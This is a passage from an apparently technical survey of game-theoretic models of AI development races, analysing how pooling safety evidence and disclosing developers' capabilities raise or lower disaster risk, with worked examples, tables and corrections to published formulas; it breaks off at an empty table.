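Evidence of a shared danger gives every developer a reason to hold back, unlike news about who is ahead. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite Krieger's (2021) study of drug development, which found that when one company abandons a project, rivals using similar technology become more likely to abandon theirs, even though they face one fewer competitor.

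In the finer-test example with $r=1$, suppose the two developers publish their scores. Together, the scores favour safety if they add up to more than 1. A dangerous technology produces such a total one time in six, so if the developers hold back whenever the total is lower, the chance that they deploy a dangerous technology falls from 62 to 17 percent.

If each developer expects the other to deploy, both still deploy, even when they agree that the technology is probably dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find the same problem in a race where both firms know the risk. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop only if its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calls this situation a trust game. Pooled evidence can persuade developers that they should all stop, but each must also believe that the others will.

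Good news can also increase the risk. The next table uses the 70 percent test again and shows how often at least one of two developers deploys a technology that is in fact dangerous. In this example, each developer deploys whenever the probability of danger is below some limit, ignoring rivalry and the winner's curse.

| Highest acceptable probability of danger | Results kept private | Results pooled |
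|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 51% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 51% |

Pooling lowers the risk in the second and fourth rows. It raises the risk in the first row, because developers this cautious are satisfied by two good results but not by one. They are acting sensibly given their evidence, so the added risk is a problem only if they accept more danger than the public would. In the third row, pooling leaves the risk unchanged, but when the results conflict, both developers deploy instead of just one.

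Fudenberg and Koh find a related effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when firms know how hazardous the technology is. Firms race if the hazard is low, but if it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Evidence that the technology is safer than firms thought could therefore end their restraint.

Competition can also eliminate the benefit of pooling information. In the model of Bobtcheff and colleagues, public failures let equally placed firms learn faster, but the firms respond by investing sooner, until they only break even again. When firms differ in how much they disclose, the more secretive one has an advantage, and rules that push all firms to disclose more can backfire. Bobtcheff and colleagues recommend reducing the rewards for being first before promoting disclosure. The firms in their model do not endanger anyone else, so the result concerns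 wasted investment rather than disasters.

Sharing evidence can also be dangerous, as Bostrom and colleagues note, for example when a test shows how to make a weapon. They also point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought it too dangerous to use. Pooling the views of AI developers similarly leaves out people who chose not to develop AI because they thought it too dangerous.

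Finally, pooling helps only if developers disagree because they have seen different evidence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a single developer that is more optimistic than society from the outset, by an amount the regulator cannot observe. Learning that society is more worried does not change the developer's mind. Taxes on harm also fail, because the regulator does not know how much harm the developer expects. The best policy in the model does not require anyone to find out what the developer believes. The regulator decides whether the developer must first test its system on a limited number of users, and then whether it may release the system widely.

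### Knowing both capability and danger

A developer usually knows something about its capability and the safety of its system, so its type has two parts. The obvious ordering ranks one developer above another if it is at least as capable and its system is at least as safe. Single crossing can fail under this ordering because greater capability can make a failure worse.

Let $c$ be a developer's capability and $s$ the probability that its own system is safe, both between 0 and 1. Suppose that deploying a safe system is worth $1+c$ and deploying an unsafe one costs $1+3c$. The gain from deploying is then

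$$G(c,s)=s(1+c)-(1-s)(1+3c).$$

A developer with $c=0.1$ and $s=0.6$ gains 0.14 by deploying. A developer with $c=0.9$ and $s=0.65$ is more capable and has a safer system, but it would lose 0.06 by deploying. It holds back because it has more to lose if the system fails. Ranking less capable developers higher does not solve this in general, because extra capability raises the gain when $s$ is above 0.75.

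Reny's theorem lets the analyst choose a different ordering. In this example, an extra unit of $s$ always raises the gain by at least 2, and an extra unit of $c$ never lowers it by more than 3. So rank one developer above another only if

$$c'\geq c\quad\text{and}\quad s'-s\geq 1.5\,(c'-c).$$

Whenever a developer moves up in this ordering, the improvement in safety outweighs any harm from the extra capability, so the developer's gain never falls. If the developers' types are independent and a rival's deployment adds or subtracts a fixed amount, single crossing holds under the new ordering, and a monotone equilibrium exists.

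Reny used this method for auctions of several identical items to risk-averse bidders. A bidder who values the first item more may bid less for the second, to keep down the price they pay for the first. Single crossing therefore fails if a higher type is defined only as one that values every item at least as much. It holds if the definition also requires the value of each later item to rise by enough relative to the values of the earlier ones.

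A second application, to firms setting prices, is closer to the AI case. Each firm knows its own costs and has private information about demand. Higher costs always give it a reason to raise its price, but the information about demand can lead it to raise or lower its price. Reny showed that under these conditions there is an equilibrium in which prices rise with costs, though not necessarily with the information about demand. Similarly, in the AI case there is an equilibrium in which equally capable developers deploy more readily if their systems are safer, but more capable developers may deploy more or less readily than less capable ones.

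The new ordering does not rank the two developers in the numerical example. If the weaker developer deploys and the stronger one holds back, an observer might conclude that the stronger one had found a fault in its system, even though that system is the safer of the two.

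## Does making capabilities public raise or lower the risk of disaster?

In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, making capabilities public can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how widely capabilities vary and how much developers mind losing. In both cases, the more capable developer has the higher race score under private information, so knowing that play is monotone is not enough to tell which effect disclosure would have.

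### The no-information equilibrium

A developer that does not know its own capability cannot base its safety level on that capability. In the symmetric equilibrium, all $n$ developers therefore choose the same safety level $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$.

Suppose one developer cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. It is now less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by $\varepsilon/n$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the highest possible capability. This increase does not depend on the number of rivals. With more rivals, the leading developers are closer together in capability, but any one developer is less likely to be among them, and the two effects cancel.

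Winning in place of an equally safe rival is worth $es$, where $e$ is enmity. Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives

$$\frac{1}{n}=\frac{es}{\mu},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to a maximum of 1. The disaster risk is $1-\mu/(en)$, or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$.

### The public-information equilibrium

When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two developers matter. Let $\Delta$ be the leader's lead in capability over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below $s-\Delta$. The runner-up would then get about $s-\Delta$ instead of the $(1-e)s$ it gets from the leader's success. It prefers to stay behind if

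$$s-\Delta\ \leq\ (1-e)s,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad s\ \leq\ \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is the lower of $\Delta/e$ and 1. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 allows full safety.

In the game's other equilibria, the runner-up takes more risk than it would want to take if it won, because it is sure of losing. The leader then has to be less safe to stay ahead. One reason to set these equilibria aside is that they rely on weakly dominated actions, like the losing bid of 5 in the auction described earlier. Emery-Xu and colleagues give another reason. In their version of the race, luck affects who wins, and the leader's safety level approaches $\Delta/e$ as the luck shrinks to zero.

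### Three conditions compared

The disaster risk for two developers is an average over all possible capabilities. The private-information row uses the equilibrium derived earlier, in which a developer with capability $x$ chooses safety level $x/(1+e)$.

| Information | Disaster risk when $\mu$ is low | Disaster risk when $\mu$ is higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1-\dfrac{\mu}{2e}$ if $\mu<2e$ | $0$ |
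| Private | $1-\dfrac{2\mu}{3(1+e)}$ if $\mu<1+e$ | $\dfrac{(1+e)^2}{3\mu^2}$ |
| Public | $1-\dfrac{\mu}{3e}$ if $\mu<e$ | $1-\dfrac{\mu}{3e}+\dfrac{(\mu-e)^3}{3e\mu^2}$ |

Some values show how the ranking changes.

| Enmity | Highest capability | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |
| 0.5 | 5/3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
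| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 3/16 | 11/48 |

When enmity is 0.5, disclosure lowers the risk if the highest capability is below 5/3 and raises the risk if it is above 5/3. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases as teams learn more about each other, but in the body of the paper they find that public information can be safer than private information when capability and enmity are both low. They suggest encouraging teams to share information in those situations and to keep it secret in others.

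Developers' interests point the same way as the public's, at least before they know their capabilities. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, notes that every developer is then equally likely to win, so its average payoff is

$$\frac{1}{n}E[\text{safety}]+\frac{n-1}{n}(1-e)E[\text{safety}].$$

This is proportional to expected safety. Developers choosing an information rule in advance would therefore all choose the safest one.

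### Weak winners and close races

Private information is dangerous when the winner has low capability, while public information is dangerous when the top two developers have similar capabilities. Two example pairs of developers, both with enmity of 0.5, illustrate this.

- If their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4, the leader is fully safe under private information because it is strong. Under public information its lead allows a safety level of only 0.2.
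- If their capabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 under private information because it is weak. Under public information it knows that it is far ahead and can be fully safe.

Disclosure therefore creates danger in the first race and removes it in the second, so its overall effect depends on which kind of race is more common. The winner is weak only if all $n$ developers are weak. As the highest possible capability $\mu$ grows, the probability of this falls in proportion to $1/\mu^n$, while the probability that the top two are close falls only in proportion to $1/\mu$. With two developers, enmity of 0.5 and $\mu = 10$, the risk is 0.75 percent under private information and 4.9 percent under public information.

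Enmity determines whether a runner-up will stand aside. When capabilities are public, the runner-up knows that it is behind and that the leader can win more safely than it can. If enmity is low, that is a good reason to let the leader win. A developer that does not know it is behind cannot make this choice. At maximum enmity, the runner-up places no value on the leader's greater safety, so this advantage of public information disappears.

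Emery-Xu and colleagues give a formula for the value of $\mu$ above which public information is riskier when the higher score always wins. Both their 2023 preprint and the published article print it as

$$\mu>\frac{(1+e)^3+e^2}{3e}.$$

The cube appears to be a misprint. Comparing the risks in the table above gives

$$\mu>\frac{(1+e)^2+e^2}{3e}$$

for enmity up to about 0.62. Above that, the threshold is the solution of a cubic equation. At enmity of 0.5, the printed formula puts the switch at 2.42 instead of 1.67, so it would wrongly rank public information as safer when $\mu=2$. It also conflicts with a figure in the preprint, which marks the two conditions as equally risky at $\mu=1.44$ and enmity of 0.9. The risks in the table agree with the figure, while the printed formula would put the switch at 2.84.

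### Does luck reverse the ranking?

Emery-Xu and colleagues' main result is that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their simulation with $\mu=1.44$ and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when decisiveness, $m$, is below about 6.

The proposed explanation is that developers respond more quickly to the role of luck when capabilities are public. If two developers know that they are close in capability, a small cut in safety nearly decides a decisive race but achieves little in a race that depends on luck. Both therefore become much safer as decisiveness falls. When capabilities are private, developers never learn that they are close, so they adjust more slowly. Luck also lets weak developers, who take the most risk, win more often.

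However, the comparison relies on the article's private-information formula, which, as shown earlier, is only approximate when luck matters. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), derived the formula by adding luck to a rival's capability before applying the rule that sets safety.

Adding luck to the score instead gives a different condition. A state with capability $x$ chooses $s(x)$ so that

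$$E[P]=m\,E\big[P(1-P)\,\big(s(x)-(1-e)\,s(y)\big)\big],$$

unless it is already fully safe. Here $P$ is its probability of beating a rival with capability $y$, and the averages are over $y$. The left side is the cost of a small cut in safety, and the right side is the benefit of winning more often.

The next table compares a numerical solution of this condition with the values in the 2022 draft, again with $\mu=1.44$ and enmity of 0.9.

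| Decisiveness | Private, approximate formula | Private, corrected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | about 24% | 31% |
| 7 | 45% | about 38% | 47% |
| No luck | 49% | 49% | 49% |

After the correction, private information is safer at both levels of decisiveness, so the switch near 6 disappears. The correction does not affect the public-information figures, because they do not depend on the approximate formula.

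Private information leads to a lower risk of disaster here because uncertainty about a rival's capability works like extra luck in the race. A small cut in safety is less likely to decide the outcome, so a state has less reason to make it. Public information removes this uncertainty and so strengthens the incentive to cut safety.

The pattern is clearest when states are nearly equal. Suppose $e=1$, decisiveness is above 2, and capabilities have a small variance $\sigma^2$. Expanding the equilibrium conditions around equal capabilities gives an expected safety level of approximately

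$$\frac{2}{m}+\kappa\,m\sigma^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is 1 with no information, 3/8 with private information and 2/9 with public information. Each step towards openness makes the race more dangerous. The order is the same at lower positive levels of enmity, provided that states still take some risk.

Decisiveness can still determine whether disclosure raises or lowers the risk of disaster, but in the opposite direction from the one Emery-Xu and colleagues report. With enmity of 0.5 and a highest capability of 1, disclosure lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent if the higher score always wins, the most decisive case. It raises the risk from about 8 to about 11 percent if decisiveness is 5. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness for new technologies, where progress is uncertain and decisiveness is low. The corrected equilibrium does not support that advice in these examples.

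Their other findings hold up better. They report that the risk with no information is never higher than with private information. Their proof uses the approximate formula to show that even the most capable state is less safe when it knows its capability. That step can fail in the corrected equilibrium, but the conclusion still holds in the cases above. With $\mu=1.44$ and enmity of 0.9, the risk under no information is zero at decisiveness of 4 and 7 percent at decisiveness of 7, well below the risk under private information. In the 2022 draft, they also conclude that no information is at least as safe as public information, but they support this with plots of selected cases instead of a full proof.

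More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to win the race. In the public-information simulations, risk rises sharply with decisiveness $m$, then falls slightly once $m$ passes 20.

### More developers

Adding developers raises the risk of disaster under no information and public information, unless the race is already fully safe. Under private information, adding developers can lower the risk, because only weak developers take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more competitors. The table shows the disaster risk at an enmity of 0.5.

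| Highest capability | Developers | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

When the highest capability is 5, increasing the number of developers from two to five cuts the risk by more than half under private information but more than doubles it under public information. Disclosure therefore adds much more risk when there are five developers. The capability at which public information becomes riskier than private information also rises, from 1.67 with two developers to about 1.94 with five.

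Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is usually the most helpful step. Splitting teams up would help only in special cases, and only if the new teams forgot what they knew about each other's capabilities. Gan also finds that each company races harder when there are more companies, assuming that the number of companies does not affect the industry's total hazard when all devote the same share of resources to research.

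### When the loser can also cause a disaster

If the loser's precautions also affect the risk, each developer has a new reason to neglect them, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. Let $\gamma$ be the weight of the winner's safety level in overall safety. Without luck, two developers with no information choose

$$s=\frac{\mu\,[\gamma+(1-\gamma)(1-e)]}{2e},$$

again up to a maximum of 1. At $e=1$ and $\mu=2$, the risk is zero if only the winner matters but 25 percent if the loser has a weight of one quarter.

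Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a larger role for the loser makes the race more dangerous in all three information conditions. Their simulations support this at an enmity of 0.9, but it does not hold in general. With an enmity of 0.5 and a highest capability of 1, giving the loser a weight of one quarter lowers the risk under private information from 56 percent to about 22 percent. In this case, worked through earlier, the weakest developers choose full safety.

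When losers can cause disasters, hiding capabilities no longer leaves the weakest developers as the most reckless, so disclosure does less to reduce the danger from reckless weak developers.

### How far the assumptions matter

The first assumption is that capabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and $\mu$. Setting the minimum at zero doesn't affect the risk in any of the three conditions, because raising every developer's capability by the same known amount would leave all the leads unchanged. A high $\mu$ therefore means that developers' capabilities vary widely compared with what they can gain by cutting corners, so a field of very capable but closely matched companies has a low $\mu$.

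The shape of the distribution matters less at maximum enmity. If two developers' capabilities are independent and luck plays no part, each developer's safety level under private information equals its average lead over weaker rivals. Under public information, the leader's safety level equals its actual lead. These have the same average, a result called revenue equivalence in auction theory, so disclosure doesn't change the risk as long as no one reaches full safety.

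Disclosure can lower average safety because safety cannot exceed 1, so a large lead cannot make up for a small one. Suppose a leader's lead is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Its average lead is 1, so it is fully safe under private information. Under public information, it is fully safe when its lead is 1.5 but has a safety level of 0.5 when its lead is 0.5, for an average of 0.75. At maximum enmity, public information is therefore never safer, provided that more capable developers are at least as safe as less capable ones under private information, as they are with uniform and normal distributions.

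The effect of disclosure on risk is harder to assess when developers' capabilities are correlated, because each developer can then infer something about its rival's capability from its own. If the correlation is nearly perfect, developers can already work out most of what a disclosure rule would reveal, so the rule does little to raise or lower the risk.

The model also takes capability as given. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this by arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to expand their budgets much. They acknowledge that a fuller model would let states choose how much to spend and whether to enter. But AI companies raise large sums during a race, and published results can affect how much they raise.

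Publishing also changes capabilities if it lets rivals copy a method. In Gan's model, three competing companies get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research. If every company publishes its capability findings at once, they slow to the pace they would keep under the common limit, because none can get ahead and each bears the full hazard that its research adds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, making developers equally capable reduces the safety level to zero, because a developer can still win by cutting corners. Sharing technology is therefore safer when it removes every way of getting ahead than when it only makes developers equally capable.

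Finally, each developer in these models chooses once, so it cannot react to what its rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh make this point about Armstrong and colleagues' model in *Racing to Ruin*. In their own model, two firms advance until they decide to stop. If each firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. If each firm learns this quickly, both eventually stop in every equilibrium.

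Faster detection can also do harm in that model when each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection at first makes firms prefer to wait for proof that the rival has stopped, which eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop at once. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate what a firm gains by hiding its progress. Two firms have agreed to advance only as fast as safety research does, at a rate $g$, where the fastest possible rate is 1. If internal progress stays hidden for a time $L$, a firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival finds out. With $g=0.4$ and a delay of half a year, the lead is 0.3, or about four months of progress at full speed. Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress,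 for example to an evaluator inside the company.

Disclosure helps in these two models because it lets firms base their restraint on each other's. The one-shot models leave out this benefit, so they may overstate the case for secrecy where firms can observe and respond to each other. Learning that a rival is far ahead is not always reassuring in a longer race either. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in an earlier version of Stafford and colleagues' model of rival states, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

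## When does monotone play settle the sign of a disclosure policy?

When developers' efforts are complements, monotone play can settle the sign of the effect of a particular piece of news, such as a leak showing that a rival is stronger than others thought. But monotonicity restricts only the direction of each response, not its size, so it does not settle the sign for a policy of publishing capabilities. The policy will reveal strong rivals in some races and weak rivals in others, and its average effect depends on which kind of news changes behaviour more.

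### News that a rival is stronger

"Stronger" needs an exact meaning when developers are uncertain. A distribution $G$ of a rival's capability first-order stochastically dominates another distribution $F$ if it makes high capability at least as likely at every level:

$$1-G(x)\ \geq\ 1-F(x)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

Anything that never falls with capability then has at least as high an average under $G$ as under $F$.

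Suppose developer A thinks B is in the low, middle or high tier with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A leak changes these to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The chance that B is in the middle tier or above rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance that B is in the high tier rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the new distribution dominates the old one. A different leak, showing that B's main project has either failed or succeeded spectacularly, might change the probabilities to 0.6, 0 and 0.4. If the tiers are scored 0, 1 and 2, B's expected tier still rises, from 0.7 to 0.8. But the chance that B is in the middle tier or above falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so neither distribution dominates the other.

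Vives and Van Zandt proved in *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities* that news of the first kind has a definite effect under conditions close to those of Athey's third theorem. According to Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, efforts must be complements, and a developer's gain from more effort must never fall when any developer's type rises. A higher type's beliefs about its rivals must also dominate a lower type's, a weaker condition that replaces affiliation.

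The game then has a greatest and a least equilibrium, and both are monotone. Any non-monotone equilibrium lies between them. If the players' beliefs about one another shift upwards, these two equilibria rise or stay the same.

The proof starts with every type of every developer making the greatest possible effort, then lets each developer switch to its highest best reply. Efforts can only fall or stay the same. Because efforts are complements, the next round of best replies is no higher, and the rounds continue until efforts settle at the greatest equilibrium. Starting from the least possible effort leads up to the least equilibrium. If a leak makes each developer think its rivals are stronger, each round of best replies is at least as high as the same round without the leak, because stronger rivals work harder under monotone strategies. The resulting equilibrium is therefore at least as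 high too.

Unlike Athey's theorem, this theorem covers developers sorted into a few tiers. Vives and Vravosinos add that it does not need a common prior, so it suits AI companies that disagree about the odds.

### Why a policy is different

A rational developer cannot expect new information to move its beliefs in a particular direction, as *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* points out. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to be strong or weak, a truthful report will move its estimate of the chance that the rival is strong from one half to either one or zero. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still one half.

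Disclosure can make one developer race more often and another less often, even when both follow monotone rules and both race more readily when they think the rival is stronger. Suppose the first developer races only if it puts the chance of a strong rival above 0.6. It holds back without disclosure and races half the time with it. The second developer races if it puts that chance above 0.4. It always races without disclosure, but only half the time with it.

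For a continuous choice, the equivalent question is whether effort is convex or concave in beliefs. Spreading beliefs out around the same average raises average effort if effort is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as beliefs rise, lowers it if effort is concave, and leaves it unchanged if effort is linear. Monotone effort can take any of these shapes, so monotonicity alone doesn't determine whether average effort rises or falls.

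This argument assumes that developers understand what the policy would have published in other circumstances. If rivals publish only their successes and a developer does not account for this, each publication raises the developer's estimate of their capability. If the developers' actions are strategic complements, the theorem of Vives and Van Zandt then does determine the sign of the policy's effect, because every publication shifts beliefs in the same direction.

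### A linear example

A constructed example, not a published theorem, separates the curvature of developers' responses from the curvature of the risk. Two developers have independent types $t_1$ and $t_2$ with the same mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Developer $i$ chooses effort $a_i$ and receives

$$t_i a_i+b\,a_i a_j-\tfrac12 a_i^2,$$

so its best effort is

$$a_i=t_i+b\,E[a_j].$$

Efforts are complements if $b$ is positive and substitutes if it is negative. A theorem by Ui (2015), in *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*, guarantees exactly one equilibrium when $b$ is between $-1$ and 1, whatever the developers know about each other.

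With private information, a developer knows only its rival's average effort, which is $m/(1-b)$. With public information it knows the rival's actual effort, and solving the two equations together gives the second formula:

$$a_i^{\text{private}}=t_i+\frac{bm}{1-b},\qquad a_i^{\text{public}}=\frac{t_i+b\,t_j}{1-b^2}.$$

Both increase with the developer's own type. The table gives a developer's effort when each type is equally likely to be 1 or 2.

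| Own type, rival's type | Private, $b=0.5$ | Public, $b=0.5$ | Private, $b=-0.5$ | Public, $b=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 2, 1 | 3.5 | 3.33 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 2.5 | 2.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

With complements, a developer always raises its effort when it learns that its rival is strong and lowers it when it learns that the rival is weak. With substitutes, it does the opposite. In both cases the increases and decreases cancel, so disclosure leaves average effort unchanged.

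What disclosure does change is how much effort varies. It multiplies the variance of each developer's effort by

$$\frac{1+b^2}{(1-b^2)^2},$$

which is 2.22 whether $b$ is 0.5 or $-0.5$. It also multiplies the gap between the two developers' efforts by $1/(1+b)$. With $b=0.5$ the gap shrinks by a third, because a weak developer tries harder against a strong one and the strong one eases off. With $b=-0.5$ the gap doubles.

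*Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) divides the variance of actions into volatility, which is the covariance between players' actions, and dispersion, which is the rest. This distinction explains how the variance can rise equally in both cases. With private information in the linear example, volatility is zero and dispersion is $\sigma^2$. When $b=0.5$, disclosure raises volatility to $1.78\sigma^2$ and lowers dispersion to $0.44\sigma^2$, so the developers speed up and slow down together. When $b=-0.5$, disclosure lowers volatility to $-1.78\sigma^2$ and raises dispersion to $4\sigma^2$, so one speeds up as the other slows down.

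The effect on risk therefore depends on whose effort creates the danger.

| What determines the risk | Effect of disclosure with complements | Effect with substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's effort separately, with risk accelerating | Rises | Rises |
| The highest effort, in proportion | Falls | Rises |
| The lowest effort, in proportion | Rises | Falls |
| Total effort, with risk accelerating | Rises | Falls |

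The first row would apply if each developer could cause its own accident and the chance of one rose at an increasing rate with its effort. The second would apply if only the fastest developer's system were dangerous. In the third row, the danger requires both developers to race hard, as in the original two-developer example, where the signs were the same.

Curvature matters within the second row too. With complements, disclosure lowers the average highest effort from 3.25 to 3.17, but it also makes an effort of 4 possible when both developers are strong. If risk were proportional to the fourth power of the highest effort, disclosure would raise risk by about 6 percent.

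These signs do not require the types to be independent. If the types in the table have correlation $\rho$, disclosure still leaves average effort unchanged, and every entry in the second table keeps its sign unless the correlation is perfect. But the effect on variance can be smaller. With $b=0.5$, disclosure multiplies the variance by 1.75 when $\rho=0.5$ and by only 1.16 when $\rho=0.9$, because at the higher correlation developers can already infer most of what disclosure would tell them.

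### When responses curve

The linear example is constructed so that disclosure does not change average effort. Research on the effects of giving players more accurate signals provides more general results.

Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, studied players who are all uncertain about the same fact and can pay for a more accurate signal of it. They found that a player with a better signal takes lower actions after sufficiently bad results and higher actions after sufficiently good ones, because it trusts the signal more. In the earlier example of a safety test, raising the test's accuracy from 70 to 90 percent would move the chance of safety to 0.9 after a good result and 0.1 after a bad one, instead of 0.7 and 0.3. In their model the purchase is secret, so rivals do not respond to it.

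In *Bayesian comparative statics*, Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno (2022) assume that every player knows how accurate the others' signals are, and study what happens to both the average and the spread of actions. They note that monotone strategies are not enough to answer this, as Roux and Sobel (2015) had already shown. The answer depends on how a player's gain from a little more effort changes as efforts and types rise. Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno's theorem distinguishes two classes of games with complements.

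- If that gain is convex in each player's effort, and the complementarities get stronger as efforts rise, better signals spread actions out and tend to raise their average.
- If the gain is concave and the complementarities weaken, better signals spread actions out and tend to lower their average.

Games with quadratic payoffs, like the linear example, belong to both classes, so in them the average stays the same.

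Even when a developer has no rival and its effort rises with its type, learning its type can lower or raise its average effort. Suppose the cost of extra effort rises so steeply that the developer's best effort is the square root of its expected type, and its type is equally likely to be 1 or 4. If it does not know its type, it chooses $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$. If it tests its system and finds out, it chooses 1 or 2, so its average effort falls to 1.5. If costs instead rise slowly enough that the best effort is the square of the expected type, and the type is equally likely to be 1 or 2, testing raises average effort from 2.25 to 2.5. A shortage of chips would make the first case more likely, since a developer could then expand only at a steeply rising cost.

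The theorem concerns signals about a player's own situation, so in a race it describes the step from no information towards private information. It does not cover the next step, publishing capabilities. In the linear example, both steps increase the variance of effort, which is zero when developers know nothing about their own types, $\sigma^2$ when they know only their own, and greater than $\sigma^2$ when they know both types.

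Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno also give conditions under which someone choosing the accuracy of players' signals should make them as informative or as uninformative as possible. For a regulator, these conditions imply that better signals increase expected harm if the game is in the first class, harm rises at an increasing rate with each developer's effort, and one developer's effort does not make another's less harmful. In the second class, better signals make effort more spread out, which increases expected harm, but lower its average, which reduces expected harm, so the result does not determine whether expected harm rises or falls.

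Curvature is also why disclosure never lowers the risk at maximum enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Safety has an upper limit, which makes it a concave function of the winner's lead.

### What the rule for winning does to the curve

In some contests the way the winner emerges gives disclosure a definite effect, even though efforts are neither complements nor substitutes throughout. Take an all-pay race between two developers whose values for the prize are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1. With private information, a developer with value $v$ spends $v^2/2$. With public information, both randomise. If the higher value is $v_1$ and the lower is $v_2$, they spend a total of

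$$\frac{v_2}{2}+\frac{v_2^2}{2v_1}$$

on average. Disclosure doubles total spending, from 0.25 to 0.5, when both values are 0.5. It cuts spending from 0.41 to 0.06 when the values are 0.9 and 0.1, since the weaker developer usually gives up and the stronger one can relax. Averaged over all pairs, total spending falls from 0.33 to 0.28.

Morath and Münster showed in 2008 that disclosure lowers expected total effort in standard all-pay auctions. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2025), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, extend this result to individuals who first decide whether to enter, but show that it need not hold for groups. In their model, the group with the best single performance wins and every participating member benefits, so members are tempted to leave the work to one another. A race between countries that each have several AI laboratories could have this structure. Sharing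 information only within each group always increases expected total investment, because members can coordinate on the one best placed to win. Full disclosure also allows this coordination and draws in more participants, but it lets weaker groups see that they are behind, so it can raise or lower expected total investment.

When luck affects who wins, whether disclosure raises or lowers total effort can depend on whether the contestant with private information values the prize less or more than its rival. Suppose each of two contestants wins with a probability equal to its share of total effort. Everyone knows that A values the prize at 1, but only B knows B's value. If B's value is equally likely to be ¼ or 1, revealing it raises expected total effort from 0.32 to 0.35. If B's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4, revealing it lowers expected total effort from 0.69 to 0.65. B tries harder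 when it values the prize more in both cases, so monotone play alone does not settle the sign.

Zhang and Zhou first analysed disclosure in this contest in 2016. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (2022) shows that full disclosure maximises total effort if B never values the prize more than A does. That suits a contest organiser but not a regulator trying to slow a race. Revealing the strength of a known underdog speeds up this race on average, because total effort rises more when the underdog turns out to be a serious competitor than it falls when it does not.

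### Why developers' interests do not reveal the sign

Economists studied a similar question in the 1980s, when they asked whether competing firms that share information about costs or demand are colluding. Currarini and Feri survey this work in *Information sharing in oligopoly* and trace its results to two effects. Sharing helps firms judge their own prospects more accurately and changes how closely their actions move together. In Raith's 1996 general model, firms always profit from pooling their information if each knows its own circumstances exactly, or if their circumstances and their errors are unrelated across firms. This holds for both complements and substitutes.

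The linear example shows why such profits are a poor guide to safety. A developer that chooses its best effort earns half the square of that effort, so its expected payoff is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\text{mean effort}^2+\text{variance of effort}\right).$$

Disclosure leaves each developer's mean effort unchanged but raises its variance, and both developers gain as a result. If the public bears a risk proportional to the square of each developer's effort, the higher variance also raises that risk, so both developers could support a disclosure rule that makes the race more dangerous.

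Firms are less keen to pool information about something that affects them all, such as the size of the market. If their actions are substitutes, pooling leads each firm to move into the market at the same time as its rivals. Currarini and Feri find that pooling is profitable in this case only if competition is weak enough. For two firms the condition is $b>-\tfrac13$, meaning that an extra unit of output by one firm lowers the other's best output by less than a third of a unit. For ten firms it is $b>-\tfrac1{11}$.

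### Reporting only above a threshold

A disclosure rule can require a developer to report only that its capability exceeds some cutoff. If developers obey the rule, a developer that stays silent reveals that its capability is below the cutoff.

The table shows how often both developers race under different reporting rules. It uses the original two-developer example, in which developers above 0.7 always race and those below 0.3 never do.

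| Reporting rule | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
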